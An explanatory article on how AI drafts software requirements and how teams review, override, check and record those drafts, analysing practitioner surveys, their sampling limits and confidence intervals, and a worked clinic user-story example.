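# Human review and override of AI-drafted software requirements: what practitioner surveys show

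## How AI drafts software requirements and where people step in

Requirements engineering is the work of finding out, analysing, writing down, checking and managing what a software system must do. The resulting artefacts range from specifications of several hundred pages to a few lines on a digital card. In agile teams, which build software in short cycles, those few lines are usually a user story, a short statement of what a kind of user wants from the system and why. Most follow the pattern "As a [role], I want [goal], so that [reason]." Each story comes with acceptance criteria, which *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terms* (Wiegers and Beatty, 2013) defines as the conditions a product must satisfy before a user, customer or other stakeholder accepts it. Developers build from the story and testers test against the criteria, so if the story is wrong, the software can pass every test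 and still do the wrong thing.

SWEBOK's *Chapter 1*, the requirements chapter of a standard guide to software engineering, divides the work into elicitation, analysis, specification and validation, and adds management over the product's whole life. *Generative AI for Requirements Engineering* (Cheng, Husen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same five parts. Elicitation means finding out what people need through interviews, workshops and surveys. In analysis, the team models those needs and sets priorities among them. In specification, the team writes down the resulting requirements. Validation checks whether the written requirements are the right ones, by review, prototype or trial. Management keeps track of versions, changes and links to the rest of the project. The order is flexible, and an agile team may take one story through all five parts in a week and then start again on it.

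A wrong requirement can become expensive if it survives these phases, because each later phase builds on it. Once the software is in use, a correction may mean changing the design, code, tests and manuals. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004), a NASA-led study, estimated that a requirements error costing 1 unit to fix in the requirements phase would cost 3 to 8 units during design, 7 to 16 during building, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is in operation. Those figures are for spacecraft, military aircraft and satellites, which involve hardware and may be nearly impossible to repair. Catching errors early is still worthwhile in ordinary software projects, but the NASA multiples are a poor guide to them, because their costs do not reliably climb this way and many late fixes are cheap.

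### From a meeting note to a user story

The AI is almost always a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to produce more of it. A person gives the model a prompt, which is an instruction in ordinary language, and source material such as notes, a transcript, a regulation or a spreadsheet. The model then writes text that fits both the material and the patterns it learned in training. Reviewers of requirements need to watch for the influence of those patterns. A typical user story has a role, a goal and a reason, and a typical acceptance criterion has a number, so the model tends to supply these details even when the source doesn't.

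Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, describe five common ways to steer the model's output. The prompt can contain the bare task, add a few worked examples, ask for step-by-step reasoning, impose rules or a template, or assign the model a role such as requirements analyst. In their example, an app review consisting only of the words "add dark mode" becomes the requirement "The system shall provide a dark mode option", or a user story in which the user wants dark mode for comfort in low light. The reviewer mentioned neither comfort nor low light, though both are reasonable guesses.

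In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) describe LENS, a system they built with the cybersecurity company eSentire and ran on twelve interview transcripts, each about an hour long. LENS first gives the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a prompt with the transcript, a user story template, a few examples and thirteen quality criteria, such as covering one feature per story, avoiding ambiguous terms and describing the problem rather than the solution. The prompt also includes an instruction to extract only what the interviewee explicitly asked for. The model returns user stories, each with a timestamp and its source passage. LENS then gives the model those stories, the transcript again and a description of the company's tools, and the model proposes requirements that nobody voiced. Each proposal includes a rationale that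 covers the problem, a tool that could solve it and the expected effect.

At the best of four randomness settings, the first step found every explicit requirement on the researchers' own list, but about six of the 22 stories it produced were ones nobody had asked for. At the other settings, between 36% and 59% of the stories were false in this way. The researchers identified the best setting on the same transcripts, so a new user should expect somewhat worse results. About two thirds of the false stories came from mentions of manual work. For example, an interviewee remarked that reviewing performance data by hand took time, and the model wrote a story requesting automation, although the prompt had expressly forbidden that inference. The rest came from talk about existing automation, including questions that ended in "right?".

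### From the chat window to the backlog

*Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer* (Steghöfer, 2026) describes how AI use changed at XITASO, a German software firm, based on interviews with eight of its product owners, the people who decide what a team builds next. The firm's in-house chatbot, available since September 2023, works mostly from text that users paste in, and they copy its answers out. In July 2025, some projects added Product Copilot, an assistant inside the work-tracking system Jira that draws on the project's wiki pages and its backlog (the list of work still to do).

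In February 2026, one product owner connected Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, directly to the Jira board and the source code through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. The product owner can now ask whether a requirement is feasible in the current architecture and draft acceptance criteria that reflect how the system actually behaves. None of the five people interviewed in December 2025 and January 2026 worked this way, and one of the three interviewed in April did. A single user at a single firm shows what the tools allow, but not how many teams use them this way. Some of the firm's customers forbid AI altogether or have not switched on the necessary connections, so the copying continues on their projects.

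Vendors are pushing in the same direction. Atlassian's *Create work items with Rovo*, a help page from the maker of Jira, explains how a user types a command, describes the goal and, optionally, links to a wiki page or video. The Rovo assistant returns a list of suggested work items. The user can preview them, edit fields or ask for changes, then click "Create all" to add the set to the project. Atlassian's *Turn conversations and content into Jira work without switching tools* extends this to emails and chat messages, and its *How Confluence agents transform your business* gives instructions for an agent that reads meeting notes or call transcripts and creates the tickets. Copying and pasting was tedious, but it required someone to handle the text before it entered the backlog, whereas with a connected assistant people have to make a deliberate step of reading it.

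### The usual faults

Practitioners complain in particular about invented details, missing requirements, generic text and wrong assumptions about the field in which the software will be used.

Invented detail is content with no basis in the source. One XITASO product owner found a generated story that assumed users must register every time they log in. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026), a study of AI-drafted diagrams of the things a system handles, counts an element as invented unless an explicit passage in the source text supports it. In one case the source described customers, subscriptions and film orders, and the model added suppliers and restocking. How often this happens depends heavily on the task. When a model derived requirements from existing code in *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026), human evaluators found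 that 7 of the 114 features it reported as implemented were not there. Six were in student software and one was in the much larger chat platform Mattermost, though the evaluators may have found inventions harder to recognise in the more complex system. Code shows what was implemented, so it leaves far less room for invention than a meeting note does.

Missing requirements are harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. Respondents to *AI for Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of 55 software practitioners, said that models omit core or unusual requirements because they are trained on common material, and that they struggle with needs nobody has stated. The LENS result fits that complaint. The system missed nothing that the interviewees had explicitly requested, but explicit requests are a poor guide to what they forgot to mention.

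The survey's respondents also said that AI turned specific requirements into general ones. A product owner whom Steghöfer interviewed attributed generic stories to missing context, and connecting the AI to the backlog and the code ought to help with this fault more than with the others. Wrong domain assumptions are harder to fix. According to the survey, AI can compare a requirement with a written regulation yet miss the interpretations that people learn over years of dealing with regulators. In about 16% of their comments on the unvoiced requirements, experts at eSentire said that the company's tools could not do what the model proposed. Hess, Vogelsang and colleagues (2026) surveyed practitioners between November 2024 and March 2025 for *Opportunities and Limitations of GenAI in RE* and heard similar reports of hallucinations and "dubious acceptance criteria". Newer models may well invent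 less, but they will still lack information that nobody wrote down, such as what happened at a front desk.

### A clinic that misses cancellations

A constructed example puts these faults in one place. After a meeting at a clinic, someone writes: "Clinic staff keep missing cancelled appointments." An AI assistant turns the note into a user story:

*As a receptionist, I want to get a text message within two minutes of a cancellation, so that I can offer the slot to another patient.*

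It adds an acceptance criterion that the message gives the patient's name and the appointment time. The draft is clear and testable, and most of it is new.

| Part of the draft | Basis in the meeting note | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellations go unnoticed | Stated | Supported |
| The user is a receptionist | "Clinic staff" | AI narrowed it |
| The user wants an alert | A problem, but no request | AI inferred it |
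| The alert is a text message | None | AI added it |
| It arrives within two minutes | None | AI added it |
| The slot goes to another patient | None | AI added it |
| The message names the patient | None | AI added it |

The draft treats a complaint as a request, which is also how most of the false stories at eSentire arose. Specifying a text message also breaks one of the LENS quality criteria, because a story should describe a problem, not prescribe a solution. Perhaps a cancelled slot should change colour on the booking screen instead. Including the patient's name is a potential domain error, because a text on a receptionist's phone can show a bystander who is seeing a doctor. The draft also doesn't cover what happens when the receptionist is off duty, which may be when staff miss cancellations.

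These additions may still be useful. Somebody has to choose a time limit eventually, and two minutes could be right. Visure Solutions, a vendor of requirements software, presents a very similar change as an improvement. In its example, a customer asks for a notification when files finish uploading, and the AI version requires it "within five seconds". The new wording is easier to test, but the customer never gave a time, and a developer who reads the finished sentence cannot tell that the five seconds came from the AI.

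### Where a person can act

People can step in at five points. *AI for Requirements Engineering* included separate questions about several of them: reviewing and approving, correcting or overriding, checking accuracy, and keeping records. A team can do any one of these without the others.

People can first step in before the AI starts drafting. Someone at the clinic may decide that the note has too little detail to give to the AI, and ask the staff which cancellations they miss and how they hear about them now. Or they can give the AI the note and tell it to leave unknown details as open questions, though the LENS prompt is a reason not to rely on that instruction alone.

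Review and approval means that a person reads an AI-drafted artefact and decides whether it may be used. For the clinic, a product owner reads the story and either accepts it into the backlog or holds it back. The story is well formed, so a reviewer who sees nothing else will find little to object to. Comparing it with the note makes the two minutes easy to notice.

An override occurs when a person changes, rejects or reverses what the AI produced, and that decision stands. The product owner might replace the text message with "a notice that front-desk staff cannot overlook", or reject the story. A connected assistant can undo that decision. If it regenerates the story from the same note a week later and the two minutes come back, the override has failed.

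An accuracy check compares the draft with something outside it, such as an interview record, a regulation or the existing system. Rereading the story, however carefully, would not show whether it is accurate. Reviewers could ask the receptionist whether the story has the role right and whether they want an alert. They could check the use of the patient's name against privacy rules, and look in the booking system's log to see whether cancellations arrive in a form that could trigger a message.

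The fifth point at which people step in is record-keeping. Traceability is the ability to follow a requirement back to its source and forward to design, code and tests. At the clinic, a link from the story to the meeting note lets people trace it back to its source. Such a link doesn't guarantee that the story is true, since LENS attached a genuine passage to each of its stories, including the false ones. A provenance record also covers the sources and AI tool used, who reviewed the draft and what they changed. The clinic could record in a single line that the assistant proposed two minutes and the product owner kept the figure without asking reception. A developer who finds six months later that two minutes is hard to achieve would then know that nobody at the clinic had asked for it.

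## What the surveys asked and how firm their figures are

*AI for Requirements Engineering* has the fullest figures on how many teams review, correct, check and record AI drafts. Lekshmi Murali Rani, Richard Berntsson Svensson and Robert Feldt, of Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, surveyed 55 practitioners for it in 2025. The figures on oversight cover only the 32 adopters, people who already used AI in requirements work. The view that teams govern AI reactively, dealing with its faults as they turn up, rests largely on their answers.

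### Who answered

The online questionnaire had 39 questions and stayed open for 84 days. The three researchers tried it out on two people, then shared it in professional Slack and LinkedIn groups and with personal contacts in the software industry. This is convenience sampling, which takes in whoever is easy to reach and willing to answer. To avoid attracting only AI enthusiasts, they presented it as a survey of current practice and invited both people who used AI and people who did not. They still warn that enthusiasts may be over-represented.

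Software developers were the largest group, with 17 respondents, followed by 12 project leads or managers. There were three business analysts, three product managers and one requirements engineer. Half the respondents had at least eight years of experience, and over 80% worked in agile teams. The shortage of requirements specialists is partly offset because developers and project leads in agile teams also write and refine user stories. However, many of them probably review requirements as one of several duties, or mainly work from requirements that others have reviewed. The paper gives job titles only for the whole sample, so the requirements engineer may not be among the 32 adopters.

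Among the adopters, 47% used AI for specification occasionally, 31% frequently and 16% most of the time. Nearly half of the people behind the oversight figures therefore handled AI-written specifications only occasionally.

### Ten practices

One part of the questionnaire covered responsible use of AI. The paper reports the results as ten percentages, each of which corresponds to a whole number of people out of 32. The last column of the table shows how far each percentage might be off through chance alone.

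| Practice | Adopters reporting it (of 32) | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review and approve AI suggestions | 26 | 81% | 65–91% |
| People may correct or override AI-generated requirements | 23 | 72% | 55–84% |
| Checking AI-generated requirements for accuracy and reliability | 22 | 69% | 51–82% |
| Training team members in responsible use | 19 | 59% | 42–74% |
| Following data privacy rules | 19 | 59% | 42–74% |
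| Making AI recommendations explainable and transparent | 18 | 56% | 39–72% |
| Assessing the level of risk | 12 | 38% | 23–55% |
| Keeping records of AI-generated requirements | 12 | 38% | 23–55% |
| Telling users when AI assists with requirements | 12 | 38% | 23–55% |
| Protecting AI tools and data from security risks | 11 | 34% | 20–52% |

*AI for Requirements Engineering*, an eight-page workshop paper, describes the practices in short labels, some of which are ambiguous. The second label, "allowing humans to correct or override" what the AI wrote, describes a permission, which a team can grant without anybody ever making a correction. Taken literally, it should apply to nearly everyone, because anyone with access to a backlog can usually edit a story. Yet nine of the 32 adopters did not report it. They may have thought the item referred to a formal procedure or to how often people actually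 step in.

Record-keeping is just as ambiguous. On the loosest reading, a team that saves an AI-drafted story in Jira has kept a record of it. A stricter reading would require a label showing that the story came from AI, and an even stricter one a full provenance record. Only 12 adopters reported the practice, so most respondents are very unlikely to have taken the loosest reading. But it is unclear which of the stricter readings the 12 had in mind, so the figure is a poor estimate of how many teams could reconstruct what the AI contributed to a requirement.

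The first label refers to "AI suggestions", and the next two to AI-generated requirements. A suggestion might be a chat answer that a product owner reads and discards. Someone who reads such answers as they arrive could reasonably report reviewing them, even if no one rereads the finished story before it enters the backlog.

### What 32 answers can support

With 32 respondents, one person more or less moves a percentage by about three points. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range worked out by a method that would capture the true share in about 95 of every 100 random samples. The intervals in the table use Wilson's formula, which is more reliable for small samples than the simple "plus or minus" of opinion polls. For a share p among n people, the interval is

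(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For review and approval, p is 26/32, and the formula gives a midpoint of about 78% with a margin of about 13 points on either side. If the sample were random, it would be fairly safe to conclude that most adopters review AI suggestions.

The record-keeping figure is less conclusive. A minority of respondents, 12 out of 32, reported keeping records, but the interval runs from 23% to 55%. The answers are consistent with either a quarter or about half of adopters keeping records. The same uncertainty applies to risk assessment and telling users, which have identical counts.

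The sample was not random. Li and Ren (2026), in *Defining AI Roles in Requirements Elicitation and Analysis*, a Chalmers master's thesis that Rani and Berntsson Svensson supervised, also recruited through networks and online groups. They left confidence intervals out of their own survey because they argued that intervals could suggest a precision that such a sample does not justify. That is a fair objection to reading 65–91% as the range for the software industry, but the calculation still shows the minimum uncertainty. Even a random sample of 32 would leave this much doubt, and recruiting through Slack groups and acquaintances adds an effect of unknown direction and size. Enthusiasts might trust the AI more and check it less, or they might have learned from experience where it goes wrong. Personal contacts may also include several people from one team, whose answers would add little information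 beyond one person's.

Some conclusions about the 32 people themselves need no assumption about sampling. If 26 review and only 12 keep records, at least 14 must review without keeping records. The number could be as high as 20, because the paper gives a total for each practice and not the combinations. These are the two extremes:

| | Greatest possible overlap | Least possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
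| Review and keep records | 12 | 6 |
| Review only | 14 | 20 |
| Keep records only | 0 | 6 |
| Neither | 6 | 0 |
| Exact McNemar p | 0.0001 | 0.009 |

McNemar's test is suitable here because the same people answered both questions. It uses only the responses of people whose two answers differed. If the two practices were equally common among adopters, these people should split about evenly. With the least possible overlap, 26 people gave different answers, and they split 20 to 6. If the practices were equally common, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 0.9% of the time. The gap between review and records is hard to attribute to chance, however the individual answers pair up.

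The order of the top three practices has no such support. Review leads override by three people. Even if everyone who reported override also reported review, the split would be 3 to 0, and three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in four (p = 0.25). The lowest possible p is 0.125 between review and accuracy checks, and override and accuracy checks differ by only one person. The survey is therefore not evidence that teams approve AI drafts more often than they correct them, or correct them more often than they check them for accuracy. The lead of review over training and privacy rules (26 against 19) may or may not be convincing, since p could be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.17 depending on how much the answers overlap.

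The gap between review and records also calls for caution, for two reasons. First, ten practices form 45 pairs, and anyone who scans them all will find some large differences by luck. A strict correction for 45 comparisons would require p to be about 0.001 or lower. The gap meets that threshold with the greatest overlap but not with the least. Second, the test assumes that every answer is accurate. If just three of the 26 people had overstated their reviewing, p with the least overlap would rise to about 0.06.

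The totals also give only a wide range for how many adopters combine the practices. Between seven and 22 of the 32 reported all three of review, override and accuracy checks, so a typical adopter may do all three or only two.

### How the other studies compare

No other study in the table below repeats the ten questions, so these figures can't be compared with a second measurement. The other studies reached different people and asked different questions, and each is strong where the survey of 55 is weak.

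Hess and colleagues came closest to surveying specialists in requirements engineering. They worked with a special interest group of the International Requirements Engineering Board, which promotes standards and training in the field, and recruited through its newsletter, a mailing list of the German Informatics Society, LinkedIn and their own contacts. Sixty-three respondents had more than ten years of experience in requirements engineering. About 130 people started the 37-question survey and 57 finished it. The researchers kept the incomplete responses, so the number of respondents varies by question. In open comments, respondents mentioned human review mostly as a burden, complaining that hallucinations forced them to spend time proofreading. These comments support the idea that experienced practitioners review AI output, but they do not show what percentage do.

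Li and Ren's survey is the closest to a follow-up. They ran it in April and May 2026, after six interviews and about a year after their supervisors' survey, and kept 67 of 73 responses. The sample included only three requirements engineers, but it also had 16 product managers or product owners and ten business or system analysts. Li and Ren asked in which situations people verify AI output, how they do it and how much they usually change before using it, which are better questions than whether people review at all.

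Two large Microsoft studies had the advantage of a known list of people to contact. For *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) emailed 5,111 product managers in one division and received 885 answers (17%). For *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) invited 8,000 Microsoft developers in 2025 and kept 860 valid responses. The researchers used the developers' written answers to draw up 35 guidelines for using AI responsibly. A year later, they asked 258 other developers to rate the guidelines, 217 at Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub and 41 at the drug company Pfizer. Requirements engineering was one of 20 kinds of work in that study.

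Chance matters much less with hundreds of respondents. With 885 answers, a 95% interval extends at most about three percentage points either way. But a large sample does not correct any bias that arises because 83% of product managers did not reply, or because Microsoft develops AI tools, gives its staff licences for them and encourages their use. Choudhuri and colleagues approached five companies outside Microsoft and GitHub, and only Pfizer agreed to take part. They think some organisations did not want to discuss their practices publicly. If the reluctant firms are the ones with the weakest oversight, studies that need a company's permission will miss them.

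Steghöfer interviewed eight of the 17 product owners at XITASO and did not try to make the sample representative. Colleagues had recommended the eight as active AI users, and all had at least five years' experience in the role. Steghöfer is also the firm's head of research and innovation, and he acknowledges that his position may have made people less willing to criticise. Even so, one product owner told him about uploading an AI-generated story without checking it, an admission that is fairly credible because it reflects badly on the person making it.

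| Study | Who took part | When | How the researchers found them | What they learned about checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI for Requirements Engineering* | 55 practitioners, 32 of them adopters | 84 days in 2025 | Slack and LinkedIn groups, personal contacts | Which of ten practices adopters report |
| Hess and colleagues | About 130 started, 57 finished | November 2024 to March 2025 | Newsletters, a mailing list, LinkedIn, direct contacts | Comments on the need for review |
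| Li and Ren | 67 survey respondents, six interviewees | Survey April to May 2026 | LinkedIn, Facebook groups, personal networks | When and how people verify, and how much they revise |
| Ulloa and colleagues | 885 product managers, 15 of them interviewed | April to June 2025 | Email to one Microsoft division | Whether people act on problems such as bias and misinformation |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | 860 developers, then 258 others | 2025, then August to September 2026 | Email at Microsoft and GitHub, managers at Pfizer | Which guidelines developers want to follow |
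| Steghöfer | Eight product owners | December 2025 to January 2026, and April 2026 | Recommendations within one firm | Accounts of daily work |

Santos, Steinmacher and colleagues approached the subject through user stories in *Adoption of LLMs in Requirements Engineering*. According to Steghöfer's summary of their survey, two thirds of the practitioners already used language models for requirements work, mainly to brainstorm and review content, and they worried about missing context and over-reliance. The word "review" needs care here, because someone who asks a model to look over a story is using AI as the reviewer, not reviewing what the AI wrote.

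The surveys' timing also limits what they can show about newer tools. Hess and colleagues finished collecting answers in March 2025, and the survey of 55 was over by the end of that year. Both predate February 2026, when the product owner at XITASO connected a coding agent to the Jira board. Answers from people who still copied drafts out of a chat window are weak evidence of what happens when an assistant writes directly to the backlog. The second round by Choudhuri and colleagues is recent enough to cover such tools, but its participants rated advice and were not asked to quantify their own habits.

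### What a yes leaves out

All of these studies rely on what people say about their own work. The 26 who answered yes to the review item could include both people who compare each story with the meeting note and people who glance at a list of titles before adding the whole set to the project.

The measure of how often people check is the easiest part of this to improve, and Li and Ren's survey suggests that checking varies with the situation. About 64% of respondents said they verified AI output when it seemed uncertain, 56% when an important decision depended on it, 50% when the task was specific to a field and 45% when sensitive data was involved. Anyone who chose any of these could truthfully say that they check AI output. The percentages don't measure neglect, because the list also offered "I will verify under any circumstances", and people who chose that may have left the other boxes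 empty. But checking output when it seems uncertain is an especially risky habit for requirements, because output that needs checking can look certain, as the two-minute limit in the clinic's user story did.

In their thesis, Li and Ren say that the questionnaire sent respondents who did not use AI straight to the end, which should have left 59 users to answer the later questions. But their percentages for verification fit a base of 66 people, not 59. Some of those answers may therefore have come from people who did not use AI and were describing what they would do.

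It is also unclear whose behaviour a respondent is reporting. "Having humans review" AI suggestions could refer to the respondent, to a product owner or to a rule that the respondent believes colleagues follow. A developer might not know that someone else logs the prompts, which would make the record-keeping figure too low, or might assume that a review takes place when it does not. Answers can also depend on who gives them, so surveying only one group can mislead. In Ulloa and colleagues' survey of product managers at Microsoft, 68% of those with staff said they encouraged them to use generative AI, while 47% of those without staff said their own manager encouraged them. The two groups were not matched, so the managers who replied may have been the more encouraging ones.

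The same study is one of the few that compared what people said with what they did. It checked product managers' reports of how often they used generative AI against the logs of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The rank correlation was 0.37, where 1 would mean that both measures put people in the same order and 0 that they were unrelated. Part of the mismatch arises because the question covered all generative AI tools and the logs covered only one. But frequency of use is easy to report, and people have little reason to feel embarrassed about it at a company that encourages it, so reports of careful checking are likely to be less accurate. Li and Ren warn that their own respondents may have overstated how carefully they verify. Siqueira, Assumpção and colleagues, in *Use of LLMs in Requirements Engineering*, similarly criticize earlier surveys and interviews for describing how people report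 using language models without examining the prompts they actually write.

Survey respondents sometimes give unflattering answers. In the Microsoft survey, 67% of product managers without staff said they were aware of ethical issues with the tools, such as bias and misinformation, but only 49% said they regularly did something about them. Good intentions are more common. Choudhuri and colleagues report that 89% of ratings favoured adopting the guideline being rated, though they note that developers may have endorsed some guidelines they would not keep following. They also discarded 25 responses because the participants had finished implausibly fast, which suggests that some people answer questionnaires with little thought.

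Overstatement could affect the gap between review and records as well as the individual figures. If people exaggerated both practices equally, the gap would remain, but review is probably easier to exaggerate. Almost anyone who has used an AI draft has read some of it and can call that a review, whereas keeping a record is a more definite claim. Part of the difference between 26 and 12 may come from this. Exaggeration could explain the whole gap only if 14 of the 26 reviewers were wrong about their own practice and none of the record-keepers were. That seems unlikely, so the gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

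None of the six studies in the table compared approved requirements with their sources to count the faults reviewers had missed. A product owner would count as a yes even after reading the clinic's story carefully, finding it clear and testable, and approving it with the text message and the two minutes still in it.

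## Which requirements decisions people hand to AI

Oversight starts before the AI produces any output, because the choice of task affects which mistakes the AI can make and how easily anyone can catch them. The clinic's product owner had a finished story to review because someone had asked the AI for one. If the AI had only drafted questions for the reception staff, a poor question would have taken a minute of a receptionist's time. If it had ranked the cancellation alert against everything else in the backlog, the reviewer would have had no meeting note to compare the ranking with. Ulloa and colleagues call the choice of task "delegation", the decision to transfer the rights and responsibilities for a task and its outcome, and distinguish it from "use", which is what the person then does with the tool.

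### Four ways to divide a decision

In *AI for Requirements Engineering*, Rani, Berntsson Svensson and Feldt distinguish four modes of decision-making. In the first, people decide alone, and in the second, they decide and have AI validate the decision. The third is AI assistance or collaboration, defined as a two-way exchange in which human expertise and AI both contribute to the result. In the fourth, AI handles the process by itself.

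| Mode | Elicitation | Analysis | Specification | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People decide alone | 39.2% | 31.3% | 32.8% | 34.9% |
| AI validates people's decisions | 6.1% | 4.4% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| AI assists or collaborates | 49.2% | 60.5% | 54.1% | 53.6% |
| AI acts alone | 5.4% | 3.8% | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| Techniques in the phase | 12 | 11 | 14 | 15 |

These percentages count answers about techniques, not people. Someone who writes user stories with AI but draws diagrams alone adds to two rows of the specification column. So 54.1% isn't the share of practitioners who collaborate with AI on specifications. It also isn't a share of requirements or working hours, because a technique someone uses twice a year can count as much as one they use daily.

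"AI validation" means that a person makes a decision and the AI checks it. Human review, which 26 of the 32 adopters reported, is the reverse. The low shares in the "AI validation" row, 4% to 6%, therefore don't show that people rarely check AI.

They may also understate how often AI checks people's work. Respondents to the survey by Hess and colleagues rated generative AI as especially useful for finding inconsistencies and unclear requirements, which is this kind of checking. Practitioners who use it that way might describe the AI as assisting them and choose the collaboration row instead. That row is broad enough to include a product owner who argues with the AI over a story for an hour and, probably, one who pastes in the meeting note and accepts the first draft.

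### What people think AI could take over

The researchers also asked all 55 respondents what AI was capable of in each phase. For elicitation, 17 of the 32 users (53%) thought it could automate significant parts of the work under human oversight, compared with three of the 23 non-users (13%). Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives p = 0.004, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper reports that users were also about four times as confident as non-users in analysis and specification, but those ratios are based on five users and one non-user for analysis, and six users and one non-user for specification. For validation, the counts were five users and three non-users.

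Non-users were mostly unsure rather than opposed. Ten of the 23 non-users had no firm view on elicitation, compared with five users. The researchers suggest that using AI can win sceptics over. This may be right, but people who expected more from AI were also more likely to take it up, and a one-time survey cannot separate the two explanations. Nine non-users viewed AI favourably but didn't use it for requirements. The researchers suspect that access, skills or cost stopped them.

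Respondents saw far more scope for supervised automation in elicitation than in the other phases (36% against 11% to 15%), yet it is also the phase in which people most often decide alone. They may have had different parts of elicitation in mind, since summarising an interview is much easier to hand over to AI than noticing that an interviewee is avoiding a question. Only one respondent, a non-user, thought AI could run elicitation without people, and nobody thought so of the other three phases.

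### Useful drafts and risky agreements

Hess and colleagues' figures are easier to interpret because they count people. About 66% of respondents had used generative AI for specification, more than half for elicitation, roughly 42% for analysis and negotiation, 39% for validation and 14% for requirements management. Hess and colleagues asked whether respondents had used it at all, so the figures include people who had tried it only once.

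The same respondents rated AI's usefulness and potential harm for individual tasks. They thought it was useful and fairly harmless for structuring a document, drafting a specification, preparing a workshop or grouping requirements. Views on acceptance criteria were slightly more mixed. Respondents saw some use but more potential harm in using AI for trade-off analysis and building consensus among stakeholders. This difference makes sense because a poor outline is easy to spot and discard, while a plausible but false account of what the sales and legal departments agreed may commit both to something neither wanted.

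These ratings differ as much within a phase as between phases. In validation, respondents approved of using AI to spot incomplete requirements and create test cases, but were divided about using it to check requirements against stakeholders' needs. In management, they thought AI was moderately useful for tracking requirements and saw little harm in it, so concern about harm probably doesn't explain the low use (14%). Hess and colleagues attribute the low use to the complexity and organisational nature of the work. A chat tool without access to the backlog is also poorly suited to tracking the requirements in it.

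In spring 2026, Li and Ren asked about eight elicitation and analysis tasks. Their scheme drops AI validation and adds "AI-led" work, which humans supervise.

| Task | Human only | AI-assisted | AI-led | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising elicitation sessions | 12.1% | 56.1% | 28.8% | 3.0% |
| Extracting requirements from raw material | 21.5% | 46.2% | 29.2% | 3.1% |
| Suggesting clarification questions | 29.2% | 41.5% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
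| Standardising requirements | 26.2% | 46.2% | 23.1% | 4.6% |
| Organising requirements | 23.1% | 52.3% | 23.1% | 1.5% |
| Detecting conflicts | 41.5% | 41.5% | 15.4% | 1.5% |
| Identifying ambiguities or gaps | 48.5% | 42.4% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Setting priorities or making trade-offs | 67.7% | 27.7% | 3.1% | 1.5% |

Respondents were most willing to let AI lead when the task was to condense existing material, and least willing when someone had to choose between stakeholders. Extraction was near the top of the tasks they would let AI lead, which is worrying because during this step the LENS system at eSentire turned remarks about manual work into requests that nobody had made.

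The row on ambiguities conflicts with another answer in the same survey. Nearly half the selections reserved that task for people, yet 56% of the AI users said they used AI for it, more than for any other task listed. Perhaps they let AI point out possible gaps but see it as their own job to decide what counts as one. Li and Ren also warn that some respondents may have marked the arrangements they found acceptable instead of the one they preferred. The table is better evidence of what practitioners consider proper than of what they usually do.

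### Why product managers hold specifications back

Ulloa and colleagues used interviews and written survey answers from Microsoft to build a framework of what product managers weigh before they delegate to AI. The first consideration is identity, meaning how closely a task fits how they see themselves professionally. The second is accountability, or who has to answer for the result. The third is personal and social dynamics, which cover how delegating makes them feel and how colleagues will see it. All three apply at the individual, team and organisational levels.

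Specifications are hard to delegate for the first two reasons. One product manager wanted AI to handle reminders and status updates but objected to it replacing "thought work" such as specifications and strategies. Another took pride in writing as a craft and felt that AI-written text would no longer be their own words. A third, who had handed a newsletter to AI, said the AI was now responsible for it but "I am still accountable", because the newsletter went out under their name. A fourth could not trust AI's output without a quick way to validate it. Teams often have no quick way to validate a specification, because they may not learn that they specified the wrong thing until people use the software.

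Social pressure can discourage or encourage the use of AI. One product manager felt discouraged by "anti-AI" teammates, and another's leaders still expected meeting notes "the old fashioned way". But one in four managers mentioned pressure from leadership to increase adoption, and one respondent complained of colleagues publicising the slightest AI experience to appear relevant. Under such pressure, people may delegate a task to AI because doing so looks good, whether or not AI is suited to it.

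The framework explains hesitation but does not measure it. In the same survey, 73% of product managers without staff used generative AI to draft or refine documents, by far their most common use, and one praised it for turning brainstorming notes into specification requirements. Hesitation and frequent use are compatible if drafting is not full delegation. A product manager can have AI write a specification and do some of the thinking behind it, but still be responsible for it and expect to take the blame.

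Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, tested how developers' identification with a task and sense of accountability for it relate to the role they would give AI. They took written answers from 448 Microsoft developers about where they did and did not want AI, and placed each answer on a five-level scale. AI has no role at level 1, only suggests at level 2, produces work that a person must approve at level 3, goes ahead unless a person vetoes it at level 4, and acts alone at level 5. The odds that developers would let AI move from suggesting to producing work fell by about 18% for each standard deviation increase in how accountable they felt for the task. The odds that they would make their own approval optional, moving from level 3 to level 4, fell by about 22% for each standard deviation increase in how strongly they identified with the task.

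These effects are modest, but they support the product managers' accounts. They also suggest that people who are accountable for the work want to produce it themselves, while people who identify with the work want the final say. The median answer was level 2 for design and planning, which includes requirements engineering, and level 3 for coding. Still, some developers were content for AI to create user stories from existing requirements.

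### Preference, permission or weak tools

Rani, Berntsson Svensson and Feldt conclude that practitioners favour collaboration over full automation, but concede that people may collaborate "simply because existing AI cannot reliably handle end-to-end RE [requirements engineering] tasks". Li and Ren suggest a similar explanation for the rarity of AI-only work in their own results. If weak tools are the reason, people should hand over more work as the tools improve, but better tools will change less if people stay involved because somebody has to answer for the specification.

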